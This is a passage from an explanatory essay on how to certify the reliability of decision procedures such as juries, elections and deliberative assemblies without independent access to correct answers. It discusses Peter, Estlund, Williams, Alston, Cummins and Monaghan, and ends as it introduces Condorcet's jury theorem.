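# Judging a decision procedure's reliability without already knowing the correct answers

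## Why certifying a procedure seems to require the answers it is meant to supply

A decision procedure is a repeatable way of turning a question into an answer. A jury trial, for example, starts with the question of whether the accused committed a crime and ends with a verdict. Elections, referendums, citizens' assemblies and deliberations that people conduct with the help of an AI system are also decision procedures. A procedure may be worth using because it is fair, or because it is the only one the parties will tolerate. But people often also trust a procedure because they expect it to get things right.

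That expectation is a claim about reliability, the share of a stated class of questions that the procedure answers correctly. Such claims vary in strength. A jury that reached the right verdict in 60% of trials would do better than a coin, and might do better than the available alternatives, without being highly reliable. In political philosophy, people who make such claims about democracy are called epistemic democrats ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). They hold that democratic government gets part of its authority from a tendency to reach correct decisions.

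One way to find out whether a procedure has that tendency is to check its track record, which compares its past answers with correct answers from another source. This is easy for a weather forecaster, because we can record the forecasts and count how often it rained when the forecaster predicted rain. But a court has no other source of correct answers to check a jury's verdict against, and if it had one, it would be hard to see why it needed the trial.

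### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the difficulty is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To certify that a procedure is reliable, one must compare its answers with the correct answers.
2. That comparison requires independent access, meaning a way of finding the correct answers that does not rely on the procedure under test.
3. Whoever has independent access to the correct answers does not need the procedure.
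4. So certification is impossible for people who lack independent access, and pointless for people who have it.

A simple case in Peter (2016), *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, makes the third premise, the redundancy objection, look compelling. A town is considering building a bridge, the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable, and the town engineer can work that out. A popular vote on the bridge's stability would be redundant, and perhaps crazy. Peter draws a general "authority dilemma" from the case. If somebody knows the correct decision, either the town follows that person, and the decision is not democratic, or the town insists on voting, and must justify the vote by something other than its accuracy. She finds an early form of the worry in the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who argued in 1955 that democracy would not be possible if there were a common good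 that people could objectively ascertain.

Not everyone accepts the first premise. The philosopher David Estlund has proposed that the way a procedure works may provide evidence of its reliability without any comparison with correct answers. The premises also share the assumption that there are correct answers for the procedure to reach or miss.

### When there is something to be right about

An independent standard is whatever makes an answer correct, regardless of whether the procedure produced it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished procedures by whether they have such a standard and whether they are sure to meet it. When several people want to divide a cake equally, they can let one of them cut it and take the last piece. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because the procedure is sure to meet the standard of equal shares as long as the cutter can cut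 straight and wants as much cake as possible. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the court should convict the accused only if he or she is guilty, but no set of rules guarantees that result. A fair gamble is pure procedural justice, because it has no standard apart from the procedure. If the bets are fair and the players join in freely, any resulting distribution of money is fair.

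Anyone who doubts the cake procedure can weigh the slices. Someone may have tampered with the roulette wheel, but an honest wheel cannot land on the wrong number, so a reliability test has nothing to measure. The circularity is a problem for the trial and for any other procedure that can fail to meet the standard for a correct result.

People disagree about whether political decisions resemble trials or gambles. Epistemic democrats think they resemble trials, usually with justice as the standard. They need not believe in mysterious moral facts to think so. Estlund points out in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that a standard is procedure-independent if it is logically independent of the *actual* procedure that produced the decision. Someone who thinks the right policy is whatever people would agree on in an ideal discussion still has an independent standard, because an actual discussion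 may reach a different result. The argument therefore applies to many people who would never speak of "the truth" about justice.

### The thermometer and the election

Philosophers of science know this circularity from the history of measurement. A chemist needs an accurate thermometer to learn the temperature of some water, but needs to know the water's temperature to check that the thermometer is accurate. Julian Reiss stated the general problem in 2008: to know the value of a variable, we must know that the measuring procedure gives correct results, and to check the procedure, we must know the value, so without independent access to either we can know neither. Chemists eventually developed good thermometers by correcting instruments and readings against each other over a long period, but that history does not show that they ever had independent knowledge of the correct temperatures.

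Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, applies the problem to politics and calls it the fundamental problem of evaluation. To know that a decision was just, epistemic democrats must know that the election behind it was reliable, but to check that the election was reliable, they must know whether the decision was just. Unlike the bridge case, which concerned the third premise of the argument, the thermometer case concerns the second, since here nobody seems to have the answers in the first place.

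A natural response is to examine what went into the decision, such as whether the voters were sincere and thought for themselves. Epistemic democrats have theorems on which a majority is very likely to be right if enough voters meet conditions of this sort. Williams accepts the theorems but doubts that anyone can tell whether an actual electorate meets the conditions. One condition is competence, the probability that a single judge answers correctly, which is apparently measured by counting correct answers. The theorems also require voters to do only slightly better than chance, so a modest amount of deception could push an electorate from just above that threshold to just below it. Williams has in mind what he calls Trojan horses, proposals that look public-spirited but serve somebody's private interest.

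Williams's main example is the Brexit referendum of 2016. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, two defenders of epistemic democracy, have suggested that campaign lies may have led British voters to the wrong choice. Williams replies that this is possible, but the lies may also have had less influence than it seems, or may have tricked mistaken voters into choosing correctly. If experts agree that a promise was misleading and polls show that many people believed it, there is some reason to doubt the referendum, but nobody can say whether the lies decided the outcome without knowing which result was right.

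Social scientists often assess the inputs to their models without first checking every output, which might suggest that this argument proves too much. Williams replies that they can do so because other researchers have tested similar inputs in similar models, whereas no comparable body of settled results exists when the output is justice. This seems right, but his examples support a weaker conclusion than the circle does. The circle, as he states it, means that we can never know whether a democratic mechanism is reliable, while his discussion of Brexit shows only that we cannot easily know. He also grants that believers in rule by experts face the same problem, so a defender of democracy may need to show only that it does better than the alternatives.

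### The same circle in perception and intuition

The same problem arises outside politics. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how we could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to give us true beliefs in the situations where we normally use it. Suppose someone glances through the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person can check by looking, but that also relies on sense perception. So does using a camera, because somebody has to look at the photograph or at the output of a machine that analyzes it. Even a science of ecology advanced enough to infer the goldfinch from general laws, much as astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune before they saw it, would rest on observations. We also can't show that the senses are reliable by pointing out that they let us predict and control events, because we find out that a prediction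 came true by looking.

A track record for the senses would list many perceptual beliefs and note whether each was true. If 97% of them were, we could conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not on the list, so the argument does not simply assume what it is meant to prove. But whoever compiled the list relied on perception to check the beliefs. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source, and he thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

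He argues that I can have a justified belief that there is a tree in front of me without first justifying the claim that my eyes are reliable. If I had to justify that claim first, I would also have to justify whatever I relied on to do so, and so on without end. So the entries in a track record can be justified, and they can support the conclusion that their source is reliable. But a circular track record cannot persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person will not accept the entries. At most, it can give people who already trust their senses in practice a reason to say that their senses are reliable.

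This may be of limited help to someone who wants to certify a jury or an assembly. Juries are not basic in Alston's sense, because evidence that turns up after a trial can bear on guilt without anyone convening a second jury. Deliberation about values seems closer to being basic, since it is hard to think of a way to check an assembly's view of justice without more reflection and argument of the same general kind. But even people who profess to doubt their senses rely on eyesight, whereas a citizen who distrusts an assembly may not rely on it for anything, and a circular argument cannot persuade such a doubter.

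The sharpest statement of the redundancy objection comes from a debate about philosophers' own methods. Philosophers commonly test a theory of knowledge or justice against their intuitions about particular cases, and adjust both until they fit. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, holds that this practice gets its authority from science, where researchers similarly adjust theory and observation to fit each other. But scientists can calibrate the instruments that supply their observations. Galileo's critics asked whether the mountains he saw on the moon were artefacts of the telescope, and Cummins holds that the proper response was to point the telescope at things of known size, shape and distance.

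Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out the conditions that Cummins places on an answer key for testing intuitions. It must cover the subject the intuitions are about. It must not come from intuition, including that of experts, or from any other source that has yet to be calibrated. It also can't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because then there is no point in giving the test. That leaves only a finished theory of the subject, and a person who had one could use it to look up the answer to any question. Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

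Irikefe objects that hardly anything could pass a test like that. The known sizes and distances in the telescope story came from human eyesight. When an optician checks a patient's vision against a letter chart, the check relies on the optician's own eyes, and if a colleague has tested those, then on the colleague's eyes. Eye tests clearly do tell us something, so the demand that every step be certified in turn must be too strong. I think this objection succeeds against Cummins's conditions, but it does not give philosophers an equivalent of the letter chart, which works because nobody disputes which letters are on it.

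### Where the redundancy objection fails

The third premise uses the phrase "the correct answers" ambiguously. Certifying a procedure requires the correct answers to some questions, while doing without the procedure requires the correct answer to the question at hand. One can have the answers to some questions but not to the one at hand whenever checking is possible but too expensive or too slow to do every time.

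Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year by a quick procedure, and a slow, expensive investigation can establish the truth about any one of them. The office investigates 200 claims chosen at random and finds that the procedure got 184 right. The best estimate of its reliability is then 92%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100) of about 87% to 95%. So the office can expect between about 8,700 and 9,500 correct decisions in 10,000. It needed only 200 investigations to estimate this, but it still doesn't know the correct answer to any particular one of the other 9,800 claims, and it needs the procedure to decide them.

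Answers that arrive after the decision have the same effect. A farmer choosing a crop in spring cannot use that autumn's harvest to decide, but twenty past harvests provide a good deal of evidence about whose advice to take.

The reply holds only if the 200 claims are a random sample of the same population as the rest, and that population does not change after the audit. If the investigators took only the claims that were easy to settle, the 92% would describe easy claims. The estimate also does not identify which of the unaudited decisions are wrong. It shows that the office's procedure does far better than chance on a yes-or-no question, but because the interval starts at 87%, it does not show that the procedure is better than a rival known to get 90% right.

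Those conditions weaken Peter's dilemma. She considers whether a mathematical argument for majority rule could escape it, and replies that it cannot if the argument presupposes knowledge of what the correct decisions are. An audit presupposes knowledge of only a few correct decisions. The auditor has no authority over the remaining cases and so cannot replace the procedure, unlike the engineer, who knew the answer to the one question the town was asking. Cummins overlooks this difference between knowing some answers and knowing all of them when he assumes that a key must be a complete theory. Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, argue that he neglects extrapolative calibration, which carries a result over from targets one can check to targets one cannot. They found no good way to do this for philosophical intuitions at the time, but thought one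 might be developed. Irikefe believes it is already feasible.

Extrapolation also has risks. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, notes that Galileo tested his telescope on earthly objects such as towers. Craters on the moon might have been a different kind of target, and opponents such as Martin Horky exploited that possibility.

The redundancy objection still holds where there is no agreed sample to start from. If people disagree about which past decisions were just, an audit of 200 decisions only reproduces that disagreement. One option is to substitute a question that does have agreed answers. William Berger and Adam Sales did this in 2019 with survey data on American presidential elections since 1980. They assumed that nearly all voters want economic growth, and their statistical model indicated that voters chose the better candidate for growth more often than not. According to the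 model, the popular vote would have flipped in at least five elections if voters had judged economic progress at random.

That is evidence about voters' ability to judge growth, but Williams denies that it shows competence in the wider sense. The candidate who is better for growth is not always the better candidate, and when the two coincide, the reasons may have nothing to do with growth. In terms of the audit, Berger and Sales sampled a neighbouring population. Whether their result carries over to questions of justice depends on how similar the two kinds of question are, and to establish that, one would again want some agreed answers about justice.

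### No access, or no access that everyone accepts

So far "nobody has independent access" has covered two different complaints. The sceptical complaint is that nobody knows the correct answers except through the procedure, or through something equally in need of a check. The public complaint is that even if some people know the correct answers, they cannot use that knowledge to certify a procedure for everyone else, because others may reasonably refuse to take their word for it.

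Estlund is concerned with the public version. He holds that political authority must be justified on grounds no reasonable citizen could object to, and that reasonable citizens need not hand over their moral judgement to anyone on important matters. So, he argues, some people could know political truths better than the rest of us without having any right to rule. The same thought lies behind his 1993 remark, quoted by Williams, about the theorems on majority voting. These require voters to be better than chance, and even if voters are, it seems impossible to establish this "publicly without independent access to the truth".

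On the sceptical version, the second premise is fatal, and the redundancy objection hardly matters because nobody could tell that the procedure was redundant. On the public version, the redundancy objection is false. Suppose one citizen knows which tax law is just. She could certify or condemn the legislature to her own satisfaction, but her fellow citizens would still need a legislature, because they have no reason to obey her that they must accept. They could not rely on her certification either.

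The remedies also differ. Answering the sceptic requires a sound method of finding some of the answers, however few people accept the method. Public certification requires answers that all reasonable people accept, so a well-founded but controversial answer key is no use. People can also agree on a wrong key, and they will then certify a procedure that shares their error.

### Doing without a standard

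Another way out is to deny that a correct answer exists independently of the procedure. The crude version is to declare the procedure correct by definition, as if temperature were whatever a certain thermometer reads. Williams reports that philosophers of science reject this for measurement because later instruments regularly turn out to be more accurate than earlier ones, which could not happen if the first instrument were right by definition. Epistemic democrats reject the same claim about majority voting because they think a majority can be wrong.

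Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends a subtler form. She drops correctness from the account of what makes a decision legitimate, rather than claiming that fair deliberation makes its results true. On her view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that is both politically and epistemically fair. For epistemic fairness, she uses four conditions that the philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed for a community of inquirers. The community must have recognised forums for criticism, respond to the criticism it receives, have public standards that critics can appeal to, and not treat wealth or power as intellectual authority. One can check all four without knowing the right decision. Peter is drawn to this view partly because of how it treats dissent. If there is a correct outcome, people who go on disagreeing with it look merely mistaken, even though their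 disagreement may reveal a problem that has been badly understood.

This account does not depend on how often a procedure is right, so there is no reliability claim to certify and no circularity. The obvious worry is that it leaves out the quality of decisions. Estlund had argued against purely procedural views that if all we want is fairness, nothing could be fairer than flipping a coin. If a coin flip seems a poor way to make law, that must be because we care whether the law is any good. Adding discussion does not obviously help. Estlund imagines a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which citizens debate as long as they like and then choose at random among all the options that still have some support. This is as fair as a vote, and arguably fairer, because no option suffers for being unpopular. Someone might answer that real deliberation gives more weight to better reasons, but Estlund says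 that calling the reasons better already relies on an independent standard.

Peter replies that deliberation is for more than choosing an outcome. Unlike a coin toss, it also lets people form their preferences, learn from one another what the problem is, and settle what should be on the agenda. She concedes a weaker form of the objection, that theories based on political fairness alone do not explain what this learning consists of, and she offers Longino's conditions to fill the gap.

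This is a good answer to the plain coin flip, but it is less clear that it answers the Post-Deliberative one, where all the talking and learning happens before the toss. Peter might say that a toss at the end violates the condition on responding to criticism, since the objections people raised would not affect which of the surviving options won. She can't defend that condition by saying that an option that fared badly under criticism is probably worse, because that would rely on the independent standard again. She needs to say that responsiveness to criticism has epistemic value in its own right, whether or not it leads to better results, and she does say that deliberation has intrinsic epistemic value. Readers who find this hard to believe will want evidence that deliberation improves the result, and to get it they would already need to know which results are better.

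## Evidence from how a procedure is built

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) starts with school tests to show how the workings of a procedure can be evidence of its reliability. If we know that a zoology test will be about fish and that Bill is an expert on fish, we can predict that he will do well, because we know something about both the answers and Bill. But we can also make predictions about a biology test without knowing much about what is on it. Students who studied will tend to do better than those who didn't. The person who wrote the test would probably do very well. A group of students working together will probably do better than any of them would alone.

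The prediction about Bill illustrates what Estlund calls a substantive epistemic argument, in which someone first states what is correct and then shows that the procedure tends to reach it. In politics, someone might adopt Rawls's theory of justice and argue that democracies tend to do what it requires. The predictions about the biology test illustrate a formal epistemic argument, in which someone shows that a procedure tends towards the right answer, whatever that answer is.

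Someone who rejects Rawls's theory will reject an argument that starts from it, but may still accept that a certain kind of discussion tends to get things right. This matters to Estlund because he wants political justifications that no reasonable citizen could object to. This requirement, which he calls qualified acceptability, sets aside only points of view disqualified as, for example, crazy or vicious. Sensible people disagree about justice, so an argument that assumes a theory of justice is likely to fail the requirement.

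We know that studying helps because teachers have marked many tests with answer keys, so a prediction based on studying relies on the keys to earlier tests, though not on the key to the coming one. We could work out the prediction about the group without any marked tests. If one student knows what an enzyme does and another knows how cells divide, each can explain it to the other, and together they can answer both questions. We have few records of right and wrong answers about what justice requires, so a formal argument for democracy has to rely mostly on explanations like the one about the two students.

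### The comparison with science

Estlund argues that trusting a method to find the truth without already knowing the truth is not as far-fetched as it may seem, because scientists normally do it. They often have no separate access to the truth against which to calibrate a research method, so they argue that the method tends to find the truth, whatever it turns out to be. A critic may answer that scientists can check an experiment against other experiments or ordinary observation. Estlund asks why anyone should trust those confirming methods. If a further method has confirmed them, the same question arises about that method, so eventually somebody has to trust a method on other grounds.

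Estlund adds that even a well-tested theory makes claims that nobody has checked directly. Scientists take the success of its predictions as a reason to believe those claims. Estlund regards this inference as formal too, and he proposes a similar one for democracy. If democracies avoid the disasters he calls primary bads, such as famine and genocide, that is some reason to think they do well on other matters. He concludes that the formal method is "familiar and above reproach".

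The regress does show that nobody can demand an answer key at every step, as Irikefe's optician example also showed. But that does not make any particular formal argument a good one. The convincing ones in science are usually specific. In a drug trial, doctors who know which patients received the drug may see improvements that are not there, so researchers keep the doctors from knowing. This removes a source of error whether or not the drug works. One can follow the argument without knowing the trial's result, because it depends only on how the error arises and how the procedure prevents it. One cannot learn from it how often drug trials reach the right conclusion.

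The inference from avoided disasters starts with cases where nearly everyone agrees on the answer and extends the result to cases where people disagree. This makes it more like an audit than like the argument for keeping doctors uninformed.

### What a jury needs to get right

The jury trial is a familiar example of a procedure that people trust because of how it works. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, attributes its reliability to the presentation of evidence and testimony, cross-examination, equality between the two sides, and deliberation among the jurors. We can describe these structural features, and see how they reduce error, without knowing which verdicts are correct. Cross-examination, for example, makes both false alibis and false accusations harder to maintain.

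An explanation of this sort helps us predict the effects of changing a procedure, which a track record alone does not. If we somehow learned that juries had been right in 90% of past trials, we would not know whether they would still do well after a reform that abolished cross-examination. Someone who knows what cross-examination is for can predict that more lies would go undetected, though not how many more wrong verdicts would follow.

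Estlund uses the jury mainly to show how much reliability a procedure needs before people ought to obey it. Even if the jury in a proper trial made a mistake, a jailer should not release a convict he believes is innocent, and neighbours should not punish someone the jury acquitted. But if courts chose their verdicts at random, it would be hard to see why a vigilante should pay attention to them. So a verdict's authority depends on the jury's tendency to be right.

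Estlund thinks the same is true of laws, which lets him claim very little for democracy. He needs to show that some democratic arrangements would do better than a random choice among the alternatives, that they would not do much worse than any undemocratic arrangement, and that the case for both claims meets the requirement of qualified acceptability. He grants that ignorant majorities may often outvote the enlightened few and that democracy is not the most accurate form of government, and he does not claim that it usually gets the right answer. With five options, a procedure that picks the best one 25% of the time beats random choice (20%) but is wrong three times out of four. Estlund also gives more weight to success on important matters, so the 25% would be only a rough measure of the performance he has in mind.

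A low threshold fits a theory of when people should obey the law better than a theory of what they should believe. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, contrasts his view with Rousseau's. Rousseau held that citizens who lose a properly conducted vote should conclude they were wrong about the common good. If a procedure is only somewhat better than random, an outvoted citizen has little reason to change her mind about the law, though she may still have a duty to obey it.

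In *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, Monaghan (2022) argues that the threshold is too low even for authority. He imagines a barista whose customers all want lattes, but the barista doesn't know this. He guesses each order by flipping a coin that lands on tails 50.01% of the time, taking tails to mean a latte. On average, he would get 5,001 of 10,000 orders right, one more than with a fair coin. Monaghan says that the barista's beliefs are barely justified, if at all, and that political decisions made by a procedure no better than this would have correspondingly little legitimacy.

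Estlund could reply that the barista fails his other condition, because the barista could do far better by asking the customers. Monaghan thinks that defending a poor procedure as the best available changes the subject from its merits to the good consequences of following it. Whoever is right about authority, the example shows that a person learns little from being told only that a procedure beats chance.

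### The model deliberation

Whether a form of government avoids disasters is in principle an empirical question, but Estlund thinks good evidence about it is very hard to get. So instead of asking "how a given regime does perform", he asks "how we would expect it to perform". He expects democracy to do better than chance because it lets people think together. Following Aristotle, he argues that the top several performers on a test, working together, would do better than the best one alone, even though each added member lowers the group's average ability. More people will think of more relevant considerations, as long as they are all discussing the same question. Scientists who defend rival theories are all asking which theory is true, whereas competing firms each ask how to increase their own profits, so Estlund takes discussion among scientists as a better guide than market competition to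 how citizens might find out what to do.

Estlund describes an imaginary discussion, which he calls the model deliberation, to show that thinking together can work. He states the purpose of some of its nine conditions, and the purpose of the others is fairly clear from what they require.

| Condition | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Everyone has full and equal access to the forum | Influence that comes from wealth, status or anything else besides the merits of what people say |
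| Everyone has the same chance to speak | A tilt towards one side because its opponents face more obstacles |
| People say only what they believe will help others appreciate the reasons for or against a view | Manipulation, irrelevance and pure repetition |
| Everyone with interests at stake is present or has an effective spokesperson | Ignorance or neglect of what the decision would do to absent people |
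| Everyone has as much time to speak as they wish | Loss of considerations that nobody had time to raise |
| Everyone has equal bargaining power | Silence or insincerity from fear of retaliation |
| Everyone credits and attends equally to what all the others say | Prejudice about who deserves a hearing |
| Everyone tends to recognise a good reason when they see one | Failure to respond to the better argument |
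| Participants take seriously even views that none of them holds | Blind spots that most of the group share |

Estlund says that one should build such a list by asking which conditions would make it plausible that a discussion tends to reach morally right decisions. This makes the claim about the model easy to accept, because the conditions exclude anything that would obviously spoil the discussion. But the condition about recognising good reasons is not a structural feature like who spoke and for how long, which an observer could check without any view about the right decision. To check whether the speakers recognised good reasons, the observer would have to know which reasons were good.

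Some empirical researchers have found that discussion distorts people's judgement. Estlund answers that their results have uncertain relevance to the model, because no real group satisfies all of its conditions. This protects the model from their criticism, but it also means that a real group's success could not directly confirm it. The model can support a claim about actual politics only if there is reason to think actual politics would reach similar results.

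### Why real politics should not copy the model

Estlund argues that, for most of politics, we should not try to reach similar results by making actual politics resemble the model as closely as possible. His reason is the problem of second best. When one of several desirable conditions fails, satisfying the others may no longer be a good idea. For example, it is good not to interrupt when most other people don't, but someone who follows this rule at a meeting where everybody else interrupts may never get to speak.

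Estlund gives the example of a debate about farm subsidies. The farm lobby has more money than its opponents, and some representatives support subsidies to attract campaign funding. If the opponents only argue politely, the money may well decide the matter. Estlund would not let them play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle in the chamber whenever somebody speaks in favour of subsidies, but he would allow that kind of disruption outside it. The noise does not help anyone appreciate a reason, so it is a further departure from the model deliberation, but it may offset the effect of the money and bring the result closer to what the model deliberation would have produced. He wants assemblies to keep to the stricter rules partly because the public can easily watch a small number of members, and partly because people remain free to protest elsewhere.

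Equality may also be worth sacrificing for better decisions. Estlund imagines a city of 200,000 voters who each contribute $5 to political campaigns, for a total of $1 million. The city then sells extra campaign vouchers above face value, at increasing prices, to the citizens who most want them, and uses the surplus to give everyone else a free voucher. On his assumptions, the smallest contribution rises from $5 to $19, the largest is $255, and the total rises to about $5.1 million. The public would hear more, but citizens' contributions would be less equal. Estlund says he has no basis for deciding whether the scheme would improve decisions overall.

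This last admission makes it hard to use the model as a checklist. An inspector could score a real debate on each condition and add up the scores, roughly as some instruments for measuring deliberation do, but on Estlund's view the debate with the lower total may be the better one. To find out, the inspector would have to judge whether the mooing offset the influence of the money, which seems hard to do without some idea of what the debate should have concluded.

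### Checking that the conditions hold

Williams doubts whether real voters meet the conditions of the voting theorems, and his doubt extends to what he calls "the formal solution", any attempt to evaluate decisions by the quality of what went into them. Estlund, too, expects communication to help only "under the right conditions", and someone would have to find out whether an actual parliament or referendum meets them.

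John Dryzek and Christian List suggest that deliberation before a vote can bring the voters up to the necessary standard. Williams replies that this only moves the problem back a step, because we then need to know whether the deliberation was good enough. In a good discussion somebody will expose a Trojan horse, but some Trojan horses survive discussion, and the people they fool will think the discussion went well.

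Williams is right about some of the conditions, but others are much easier to check. Observers can find out whether employers threatened their workers, or whether a minority had a spokesperson, without deciding who was right. Williams himself points out that people often call an election honest although they dislike the result, or criticise one that went their way. But observers cannot easily tell how much a shortfall matters. If one side had 55% of the speaking time, the debate was unequal, but we cannot tell from the percentage whether the inequality changed the outcome.

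Williams's objection does less damage to Estlund's claim than it would to a claim that some existing democracy is reliable. Estlund claims only that people could set up a democracy that does better than chance, and a conditional argument can support that. He says that judging how well democratic arrangements would avoid even the primary bads would take much more institutional detail and empirical research than his book contains. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular assembly needs to know whether it satisfies the argument's conditions well enough, and Williams's objection still applies there.

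### Good features with harmful companions

Even if an observer could confirm that an assembly has all the right features, those features might come with harmful ones. Estlund relies on this possibility when he argues against John Stuart Mill, who proposed giving extra votes to people with more education. Estlund grants that a good education helps people to rule wisely, other things being equal. But educated people also differ from other citizens in race, class and other respects, and the resulting biases may outweigh the benefit of their education.

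A supporter of Mill might answer by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the whole population in race, class and gender. Someone could still suspect that the sample contains a disproportionate number of racists, which nobody could realistically test. Estlund calls such a feature empirically latent. A more cautious doubter might suspect only that educated people share some damaging trait that nobody has identified yet, which Estlund calls a conjectural feature. He says that, given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others, a person could have either suspicion without being crazy or malicious. Mill's proposal therefore fails the requirement of qualified acceptability, even if neither suspicion is correct.

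The same reasoning seems to count against almost any structural feature. A forum open to everyone will admit people with relevant knowledge, but it may also favour well-organised fanatics. Unlimited speaking time may bring out more considerations but also reward whoever can stay longest. If a sensible suspicion is enough to reject Mill's argument, it might also be enough to reject the case for deliberation.

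Estlund sees that the point may count against equal voting. Suppose someone proposes that rural citizens vote in only some elections, so that they have more time for farm work. The objection that the country would lose a valuable rural perspective credits rural voters with a special insight, and they might also have limitations that outweigh it. Estlund therefore does not defend equal voting as more accurate. He treats it as a default because unequal voting adds an element of rule by some people over others, which requires justification. He also considers whether universal literacy could make decisions worse by depriving the public of illiterate people's perspective. He supposes that nobody could reasonably think so, but admits that he has no general theory from which this follows.

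A default determines who must give a justification, but it is not evidence that public discussion leads to correct decisions. Estlund needs such evidence because he claims that democracy does better than random. Unlike a fair coin, a discussion can be biased towards the wrong answer, and if the bias is strong enough, the discussion will do worse than the coin. A suspicion of hidden bias therefore bears directly on his claim.

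How serious this is depends on the standard of proof. If we only want to know what the evidence supports, a vague suspicion need not defeat a structural argument. Someone who doubts the value of cross-examination, for example, should be able to say what harm it does. But qualified acceptability is a stricter test, and under it Estlund has let a vague suspicion defeat Mill's argument. Estlund could reply that Mill ranks citizens by their wisdom, and that the history of such rankings gives people special reason to be suspicious of them. This is a reasonable ground for treating votes differently from other matters. It is less convincing as a defence of public deliberation, since history also gives people reasons to worry about what crowds and assemblies will do.

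### Recognising a good reason

Much depends on whether people tend to recognise good reasons, as the example of the cooperating students shows. Suppose two students take a true-or-false test with 100 questions. Each would get 60 right alone, and their errors are independent. On average, both will be right on 36 questions and both wrong on 16, which leaves 48 where only one is right. If discussion always leads them to the right answer on those 48, they will score 84. If the student who is wrong wins the argument half the time, they will score 60, no better than working alone. If the student who is wrong always wins, they will score 36, which is worse than the 50 they would average by guessing.

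We expect biology students to come closer to 84 than to 36, because a student who knows the answer can usually give an explanation that the other student will accept. But people who disagree about morality often disagree about what counts as a good reason. One citizen may think that scripture bears on whether the law should permit assisted suicide, while another thinks it is irrelevant. Both can accept that good reasons tend to win in discussion and still expect different reasons to win. The formal argument was meant to work without assuming which answers are right. It does, but it assumes that people can tell good reasons from bad ones even on questions where they disagree about which reasons are good.

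Siscoe's *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection* raises a more general doubt about the arguments of Estlund and Hélène Landemore, another defender of epistemic democracy. On Siscoe's reading, both think that open discussion gives citizens better reasons for their political beliefs, and that this makes the beliefs more likely to be true. Siscoe argues that philosophers have not established that better reasons make beliefs more likely to be true. People in a world where a demon deceives everyone would have the same experiences as we do, so they would seem to have equally good reasons for their beliefs. But nearly all of those beliefs would be false, so these people could deliberate superbly and still get every political decision wrong.

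We can't show that good reasons at least make a belief probable by arguing that people who have such reasons are right in most possible situations. Those people are right in infinitely many possible situations and deceived in infinitely many others, and Siscoe points out that one can group the situations so that either kind appears to be in the majority.

Siscoe considers the reply that only the actual world matters, and objects that it makes the case for democracy contingent, since theocracy might be more accurate in a world where God revealed the truth to a few people. This objection would trouble someone who wants to show that democracy is the best form of government in every possible world, but not necessarily someone who wants to know whether an actual assembly is reliable. A thermometer can likewise be reliable even though it would fail under different laws of physics.

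The same problem can arise without a demon. In a society where nearly all free people regarded slavery as natural, they could have given one another equal time, listened carefully, and still been persuaded by the wrong considerations. Estlund's model partly addresses this case, because it requires that enslaved people be present or have effective spokespersons, and that the others give their arguments equal credit. The structure of a discussion can therefore expose people to reasons they would otherwise never hear, but it does not guarantee that they will respond to those reasons.

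Estlund also replies, more broadly, that only an extreme sceptic would deny that people have the modest abilities his argument requires. Someone who thinks people are no better than chance at recognising moral reasons has no good ground for her own belief that a law is unjust. This is a strong answer to general scepticism, but a person may recognise good reasons on most subjects and still be worse than chance on one where her interests or prejudices distort her judgement. We cannot identify those subjects from a formal argument about deliberation in general.

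### Structure as evidence of unreliability

It is often easier to learn from a procedure's structure that it is unreliable than that it is reliable. Monaghan mentions a bribed judge, whose decision is not legitimate, but the example also bears on accuracy. Suppose a judge acquits every defendant who pays him. The guilty and the innocent who pay get the same verdict, so the verdict is no evidence of whether they are guilty, and we can know this without knowing whether any of them committed a crime. Unheard evidence is a similar case, though usually less extreme. If a court refuses to hear an alibi witness, her testimony cannot affect the verdict, however good the alibi is.

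Showing that a trial is reliable from the way it works requires knowing that many conditions hold and that nothing unnoticed outweighs them, but a single fault can be enough to show that it is unreliable if that fault stops the verdict from depending on the facts. Monaghan calls a procedure's failures predictable when its design does not suit the task or when it receives the wrong inputs. A court that convicts people on confessions obtained by torture is a plausible example, since innocent people also confess under torture.

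Most faults, like the lies in the Brexit campaign, do not break the connection with the truth so completely. An apparent fault may also be a remedy, like the loudspeakers outside the assembly. An unreliable procedure can still give the right answer, since some of the defendants who paid the judge may well have been innocent. When a bribe comes to light, the court should hold a new trial, because the bribe discredits the acquittal without showing that the defendant was guilty.

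## Evidence from mathematical proofs about procedures

A mathematical proof can give a figure for how often a jury will be right, whereas an argument from structure can show only that, for example, cross-examination makes false alibis harder to maintain. The best-known such proof is of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The theorem appeals to epistemic democrats because one can prove it without knowing the right answer to any question the voters face.

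### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group voting by majority between two options, exactly one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right does not change the probability that another was. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to choose the correct option, and its probability of doing so approaches 1 as the group grows.

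If the number of voters, *n*, is odd, the majority is right whenever at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are right. The probability of this is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Take three voters with a competence of 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The effect is much larger in big groups, as the next table shows.

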